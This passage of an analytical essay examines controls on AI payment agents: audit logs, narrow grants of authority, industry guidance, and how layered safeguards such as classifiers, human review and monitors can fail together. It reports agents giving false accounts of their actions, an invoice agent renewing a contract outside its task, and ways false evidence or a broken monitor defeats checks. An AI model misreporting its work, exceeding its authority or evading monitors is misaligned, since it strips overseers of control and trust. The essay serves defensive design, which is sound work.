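An audit examines what has already happened, but it can still end a pattern of misuse that nobody noticed at the time, help the company recover money and show which rule to change. It also deters employees. Dykstra observes that a colleague who signs something off can be questioned and punished, while an agent's approval makes nobody responsible unless the organisation has assigned responsibility to someone. Because a company can't discipline the payments agent, it can instead make a named manager answerable for the agent's grant of authority and its renewals.

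OpenAI's minimum record covers who started the task, which agent carried it out, the context and policy that applied, the action and its destination, any approvals, and the actual effect. Silverlock adds that the components enforcing the rules should write the log, so that it doesn't depend on the model's own account of what it did. Zhong and colleagues' cases support this. Among those where the agent's reaction was known, the agent carried on as if nothing had gone wrong in 68% and gave a false account in 11%.

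An accurate log can still be incomplete, because it misses whatever happens outside the monitor's view. It may also go unread. The payments company should compare the bank's own statement with orders and deliveries, since the agent writes none of these records. If the company makes this comparison once a month, an agent could use four five-day grants, with a combined limit of $400,000, before anyone checks.

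### Two sets of guidance

OpenAI's August 2026 guide and the Frontier Model Forum's June 2026 brief both call for narrow grants of authority, enforced by software outside the model. OpenAI recommends placing controls close to the effects they limit, such as setting spending thresholds in the payment system. The Frontier Model Forum mentions a proposal to keep any agent from having all three parts of what Willison calls the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally. This would help prevent leaks, but it doesn't address an agent that pays an inflated invoice, which requires no private data.

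Both publications also recommend that people approve consequential actions, but the Forum is more doubtful about how well this works. It warns that users who click through prompts may create an "illusion of oversight", and that nobody can review every output when many agents work in parallel. It suggests that people may come to supervise whole workflows and step in only for consequential, sensitive or uncertain actions.

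The Forum gives the model's own behaviour a larger role. Its brief begins with training models to resist injected instructions and to rank instructions by source, and recommends classifiers as a further layer. But it calls these methods probabilistic and says security shouldn't rely on detection alone. OpenAI accepts that instructions can improve an agent's judgement, but wants authorisation to hold when agents are "mistaken or misaligned". A model reviewer may recommend that a person take a look, but it should never be the only protection against an effect that must not happen automatically.

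In one of OpenAI's examples, an invoice agent notices that a document-signing subscription is about to lapse and tries to renew it. The supplier and the amount may both be permitted, but OpenAI argues that the agent should still stop, because renewing means signing a contract, which isn't part of its task. A "pay against an order" procedure would block the renewal even without a purpose check, since nobody has ordered it.

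The Forum and OpenAI disagree most clearly about responsibility. The Forum divides it among model developers, the companies that deploy agents, tool providers, outside services and users. OpenAI says whoever deployed the agent remains responsible for the outcome, although it assigns some duties to the platform operator. OpenAI sells models and agents to the companies that deploy them, so it has an interest in holding those companies responsible. Neither publication reports tests of how much protection each layer adds.

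### Whether the safeguards fail together

Advice to use several layers assumes that one will catch what another misses. If three safeguards each miss 10% of harmful actions and fail independently, all three miss only 0.1%. But they may have a weakness in common. Let *s* be the chance that a single problem defeats all of them, and *p*₁, *p*₂ and *p*₃ the chances that each one fails otherwise. The chance that all three fail is

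*s* + (1 − *s*)*p*₁*p*₂*p*₃.

If *s* is 2%, the result is about 2.1%, roughly twenty times the figure for independent safeguards. Improving each safeguard then helps very little unless *s* also falls.

In Anthropic's experiment, the testers and the classifier judged the same commands, which provides some evidence about whether their failures are independent. The testers refused 137 of the 937 commands that the classifier blocked (15%), but only six of the 116 that it allowed (5%). They should have refused about 16 of those 116 if the two had failed independently. The difference is unlikely to be chance, although repeated use of similar commands could have exaggerated it. Some commands probably look harmless to both people and classifiers.

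Human review alone would therefore have missed 910 commands, the classifier alone 116, and the two together 110, so adding human review to the classifier would have prevented only six misses. In practice it might prevent even fewer, since people who know that a classifier has already checked a command may look at it less carefully.

Safeguards can also fail together when they rely on the same information. If someone enters a false delivery in the warehouse system, the payment procedure will accept the invoice, the manager will see the delivery on her approval screen, and the auditor will later find that the records match. Dykstra describes how attacks on different parts of the process can reinforce each other. For example, misleading evidence does more damage when the agent has too much authority and the people supervising it are overloaded.

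The programs that enforce the rules can also share a weakness. Silverlock places one monitor around the agent's tools and another on the network, so that a fault in one should not disable the other. But both rely on the same policy and the same record of what the agent has read, so he requires them to refuse requests when that shared system fails. This protects against an outage, but not against a wrong policy, which both monitors would enforce.

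A spending limit doesn't depend on the warehouse's records or the manager's attention, so it still holds when false evidence has got past both, but it does depend on the company's monitor. If the company's bank also enforces the $20,000 daily limit on its own systems, an agent that breaks the monitor would still have to get past the bank.
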